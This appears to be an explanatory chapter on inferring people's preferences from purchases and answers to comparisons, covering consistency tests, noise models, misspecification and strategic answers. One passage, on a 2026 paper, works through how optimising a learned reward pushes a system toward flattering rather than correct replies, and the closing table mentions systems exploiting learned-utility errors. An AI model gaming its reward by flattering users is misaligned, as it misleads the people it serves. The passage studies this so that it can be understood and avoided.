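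Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with a single purchase. A coin toss determines which of two assets pays out. The first costs 2 per unit and the second costs 1. The buyer has 2 to spend and chooses one unit of the first, although two units of the second would have given the same chance of a bigger prize. The purchase satisfies GARP because there is no other purchase for it to contradict, but it rules out every utility function that assigns higher utility to better odds of more money.

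When there are many goods, almost any set of purchases passes the test, though Crawford and Tian note that an experimenter can partly offset this by choosing budgets that cross more often. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) proposes checking any model by generating random behaviour and measuring how closely the model can fit it. If the model fits random behaviour nearly as well as real choices, its good fit is little evidence that people choose as it assumes.

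The most direct check is to fit the model to some of the purchases and see whether it predicts the rest better than a simple rule, such as assuming the person splits their budget the same way as last time.

### Testing answers to comparisons

With comparisons, a contradiction may be an ordinary mistake, so the test is whether the number and kind of mistakes the user makes match the model's predictions. The user from the earlier examples has a weight of 0.52 on coffee and β = 10.

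The learner can repeat a question some days later, hidden among others so that the user doesn't answer from memory. If the user picks one option with probability p, the two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 94% for coffee against fruit, and 52% for coffee against bread and fruit together. If the user is inattentive and answers one question in five at random, agreement drops to 78% on the easy question but only to 51% on the close one. Repeating easy questions is therefore a good way to detect inattention, even though their answers provide little information about the weights.

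Cycles are another check. Our user will sometimes choose coffee over bread, bread over fruit and fruit over coffee. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this happens in about 2.2% of rounds of the three questions. The reverse cycle is equally likely because the odds of choosing a over b are e^(β(u(a) − u(b))), so the odds around any loop multiply to 1.

A user whose cycles mostly go in one direction doesn't fit the model, however large the noise. For example, if three coffees cost 3, 4 and 5 and the more expensive ones taste better, a user who ignores a price difference of 1 but not of 2 will always choose the second over the first, the third over the second and the first over the third. The learner needs a model in which the importance of price depends on which two options are being compared.

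It is easy to test for order effects by showing each pair in both orders. Suppose being listed first adds 0.7 to an option's log-odds. Our user then picks the unit of coffee over bread and fruit 75% of the time when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. A learner that always lists coffee first would estimate coffee's weight at 0.555, when the true value is 0.52. Randomising the order brings the estimate to 0.518, and fitting the order effect as an extra parameter removes the rest of the error.

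Finally, the learner can check its calibration on answers it didn't use for fitting. It groups them by predicted probability and compares each prediction with how often the user chose the favoured option. If the model predicted 90% and the user chose that option 75% of the time, the observed log-odds are half the predicted log-odds. If the other groups show the same ratio, so that a predicted 60% turns out to be 55%, the learner has overestimated β. If each group needs a different correction, the problem is more likely a missing feature or the wrong kind of noise.

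The held-out questions have to differ from one another. The earlier learner that saw only hampers gave coffee a weight of 0.82 because it assumed β = 10 instead of 12. It still predicts the hamper choices correctly, so more hamper questions would never reveal the error. But it also predicts that the user will pick coffee over bread and fruit 99.8% of the time, when the true figure is 62%, so a handful of questions about that choice would reveal it.

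### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

These tests can show that a model mispredicts choices, but not which of the user's choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can identify those mistakes.

A person's behaviour depends on a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Someone who buys bread every day may like bread and choose well, hate bread and reliably choose the worst option, or want nothing and act from habit. All three would do the same thing in every situation, so watching them in more places wouldn't tell them apart. Without any assumption about the planner, a learner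 can't rule out any reward function, and whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and they argue that this doesn't help. Given a program for the behaviour, three bad explanations take only a few more lines:

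- The person wants nothing, and the planner always produces this behaviour.
- The person's only reward is for doing exactly what they do, and they maximise it.
- The person's only penalty is for doing exactly what they do, and they choose whatever is worst for them.

They say a sensible explanation would probably be longer, because it must also describe the person's biases. For any sensible explanation, there is also another of about the same length in which the reward is reversed and the planner minimises it.

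One objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics, which few people believe. The history of the universe can also be divided into laws and initial conditions in absurd ways, such as an empty starting point and a single law that lists everything that ever happens. The bad explanations are built from a program for the behaviour, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program, and that program might consist of the person's real wants and biases. The sensible explanation is complicated, but the argument works only if it is more complicated than the bad ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann support that step much less rigorously than the others.

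Defenders can answer that physicists mostly need the right predictions, and every division of the same history gives those. Here the division itself matters, and so many divisions are of similar length that the shortest would be the one we wanted only by coincidence. I find the reversed twin the hardest case to dismiss, since it differs by only a couple of minus signs.

This ambiguity matters to a learner that is supposed to do better than the user, because it has to decide which choices to copy and which to correct. A learner that only predicts choices can ignore it, since all the explanations predict the same ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the first kind of learner needs "normative assumptions" that observation can't supply. Every method described so far already makes one such assumption, that people choose what is better for them more often than not. This rules out the reversed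 twin, but it doesn't settle whether a nightly bar of chocolate is a pleasure or a lapse. Asking the user helps only if the learner also assumes that what people say about their mistakes is roughly right.

### How a slightly wrong model distorts the result

Even a sensible model of how a person chooses will have some details wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much these mistakes matter when a learner infers a reward function from a person's actions over time. They measure the error in the learned reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the true and learned rewards rank all policies the same way and 0.5 means that they are nearly unrelated.

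If the learner has the wrong discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, no guarantee of an error below 0.5 is possible, however small the mistake. Suppose each state s has an arbitrary number Φ(s), and γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path these additions cancel except for the starting value, so they don't change the person's behaviour and the learner can't detect them. But they cancel only if γ is right. If the learner assumes 0.99 and the person's factor is 0.98, an extra 0.01 × Φ(s′) remains at every step. If Φ = 100 in some state, the learned reward may include a bonus of 1 for entering that state, even though the person never wanted it.

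The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about how actions change the world. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also have large effects. Near a tie, for example, a shift from 51% to 49% in how often the person chooses an option reverses the inferred preference.

A wrong noise level β does no such harm if the learner sees the person's whole policy and is free to rescale the reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, showed that the error then changes only the reward's scale, which leaves the ranking of policies intact. In the hamper example, a wrong β badly distorted coffee's weight because the learner had only one kind of question and its weights had to sum to one, so the error went into the ratios between the weights.

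These are worst cases over all possible reward functions. A learner that knows the reward depends on a few features may be able to rule out the harmful additions, and a user's choice between baskets today involves no discounting. But more data doesn't correct a wrong model. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies comparisons of action sequences when the learner has an inexact model of the environment. The bound on the learner's error has one term for the limited number of answers and a separate term for the inexact model.

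Optimising the learned utility can then make the error worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the learned reward as a mixture, αq + (1 − α)s, where q is what people really accept and s is something that only correlated with it in the data. Suppose a system is equally likely to write a correct reply or a flattering one. If α = 0.4, the correct reply (q = 1, s = 0) gets a reward of 0.4 and the flattering one (q = 0, s = 1) gets 0.6. Training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(reward/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Liu and colleagues describe this penalty as the usual safeguard. With λ = 0.1, the share of correct replies falls from 50% to 12%. With λ = 1, it falls only to 45%, but the system would also learn more slowly from an accurate reward.

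A learner can also look for behavior that its model doesn't explain and ask the person about it. Some robots check how well any of their candidate reward functions explains a person's demonstration, and flag what none of them explains. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses such a check to choose which comparisons the robot asks about next, so the person doesn't have to give more demonstrations.

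### Answers meant to influence the next question

People who answer a learner's questions may try to influence what it offers next, like the shopper who bought bread to mislead the seller about coffee. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) gives an example from an experiment on beliefs. A subject who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain has 1 to spend on two assets. One pays 1 per unit if it rains, and the other pays the same if it stays dry. Both cost 1 per unit at first. The experimenter then doubles the relative price of whichever asset the subject bought, as a binary search would, and the subject chooses again. Finally, the experimenter pays out one of the two choices at random.

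An honest subject buys the dry-weather asset twice, getting one unit at first and then three quarters of a unit at the higher price of 4/3, and earns 0.61 on average. A subject who buys the rain asset first can then buy the dry-weather asset at a price of 2/3 in the second round, and earns 0.675 on average. The experimenter concludes that this second subject thinks rain is more likely than not.

Echenique and Prasad solve this by making the payment depend only on the last question. To find the sure amount someone values as much as a lottery, the experimenter runs a binary search and then pays either the final amount or the lottery. The probability of paying the sure amount falls as the amount rises. Subjects still overstate the lottery's value to them, but only by about one step, so the experimenter can correct for it and needs only on the order of log(1/ε) questions.

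However, the incentives in this scheme are very weak. The proof requires the probability of paying the sure amount to fall by a factor of at least 2M/(Kℓ) from each step to the next, where M is the range of utilities, K the smallest slope of the utility function and ℓ the step size. With 100 steps and linear utility, that factor is 200. A subject whose true value is halfway up the scale would almost never receive the sure amount, so would have no practical reason to answer carefully.

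For linear utility there is also a method that makes honesty strictly best. The learner prepares a basket for each candidate weight vector, namely the one that a user with those weights would like most, and asks the user to compare each new basket with their favourite so far. At the end the user gets the winner, so a lie can only leave them with something worse. But the number of questions grows exponentially with the number of features. For beliefs about n possible events, Echenique and Prasad do much better, with on the order of

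n^(3/2) log n × max(log(n/ε), log(1/τ))

questions, where τ is the most that a subject can gain by lying. For ten events and ε = τ = 0.01, this is about 500 with constants set to one.

Someone whose answers only improve their own recommendations has little reason to lie. The risk of lying is greatest when the learner pays for answers or uses them to set prices.

### Near-ties and second-hand data

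An active learner also tends to ask about options that the user can hardly tell apart. Suppose our user can't distinguish utilities that differ by less than 0.05, and then takes the option listed first. The learner runs the earlier binary search, always listing the unit of coffee before the mixture. The user chooses the mixture only when it is worth more than 0.57, so the search converges on 0.57 instead of 0.52. Every answer fits this estimate, and repeating the questions gives the same answers. Listing the mixture first gives 0.47, and the gap between the two estimates shows that the listing order affects the user's choices.

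Dziewulski and colleagues describe a version of the consistency test for users who can't tell some baskets apart. It counts only comparisons in which the rejected basket was strictly cheaper. Purchases pass if they fit a utility function with a threshold below which the user doesn't notice differences in utility. In a questionnaire, the learner can allow the answer "about the same".

Answers collected to fit one model can also be poor data for fitting another. A learner that assumes utility is linear soon stops asking about trade-offs it has estimated with confidence. If a designer later adds a feature for the time of day, the old data may contain few evening choices. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with comparisons collected under a different distribution from the one where the reward model will be used. It weights each comparison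 according to how much more common it is in the new setting than in the old one.

Such weights can't replace missing data. Suppose only ten of 1,000 answers involve bread, but half of the new choices will. Each bread answer then gets a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5, and the 1,000 answers estimate an average only about as precisely as 40 equally weighted ones would. If none of the old answers involve bread, no weights will help. Choosing a small share of the questions at random from the start makes later reuse safer and also provides a fair sample for the calibration check.

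### Users who are still finding out what they like

All the models so far assume that users know their own utility function. But someone new to coffee may reject it for months because the first cup was bad. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies a user who rejects recommendations that seem clearly worse than the alternatives, updates their opinion after trying the ones they accept, and never tells the system how much they enjoyed them.

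The system can still find the best option with probability at least 1 − δ, but it needs on the order of 1/δ interactions. Yao and colleagues prove that no system can do better. If the system could observe how much the user enjoyed each option, it would need only on the order of log(1/δ) interactions. With constants set to one, reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the first number from 100 to 1,000 and the second from about 5 to 7. Asking for a rating after each try could therefore greatly reduce the number of interactions needed.

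*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers an observer who only watches the user choose. It first assumes that the user is "no-regret", meaning that their average loss compared with the best fixed option shrinks to zero over time. Under this assumption, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer that always proposes the user's last choice has a total loss at most 1 higher than the user's. But no observer can be sure of recovering the utility function, because the user may settle on coffee without ever showing whether they prefer bread or fruit.

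Recovery becomes possible under the stronger assumption that the user's estimates converge to their true utilities and that the user makes Bradley–Terry-style mistakes around those estimates. Such a user still chooses bread and fruit occasionally, and how often they choose each option reveals its utility, given β and a convention for the constant. Early choices distort these frequencies, but their share of the record shrinks as the user makes more choices.

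### Warning signs and what to do about them

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases form loops, and the rejected baskets were much cheaper | Tastes changed, several people share an account, or the data lump different products together | Split the record by person, season or product; allow for some purchases that don't fit |
| The efficiency index is high, but the model predicts new purchases badly | Many goods, budgets that rarely cross, or the wrong form of utility function | Compare several models on held-out purchases; vary the prices more |
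| The user contradicts themselves on easy repeated questions | Inattention, or a change of mind | Ask fewer questions at a time; add a fixed rate of random answers to the model |
| Cycles mostly run in one direction | A feature's importance depends on the pair | Let the weights vary with the context; ask the user for reasons |
| Answers change when the options swap places | The user favours one position, especially in near-ties | Randomise the order and estimate its effect; allow "about the same" |
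| Predicted probabilities are all too extreme by the same factor | The assumed β is too high | Refit β on varied questions |
| Each group of predictions needs a different correction | A missing feature or the wrong kind of noise | Add features; ask about choices the model can't explain |
| Answers keep moving later offers in the user's favour | Strategic answers | Choose payments that a lie can't improve; don't use the answers to set the user's prices |
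| The model does well on chosen questions and badly on random ones | The data were collected for another model or purpose | Reweight the answers; collect random ones |
| The learned utility of proposals rises while users' approval falls | The system exploits errors in the learned utility function | Stay closer to familiar options; collect new answers about current proposals |
| Choices drift for a while and then settle | The user is still exploring | Give early choices less weight; ask for ratings after the user has tried something |
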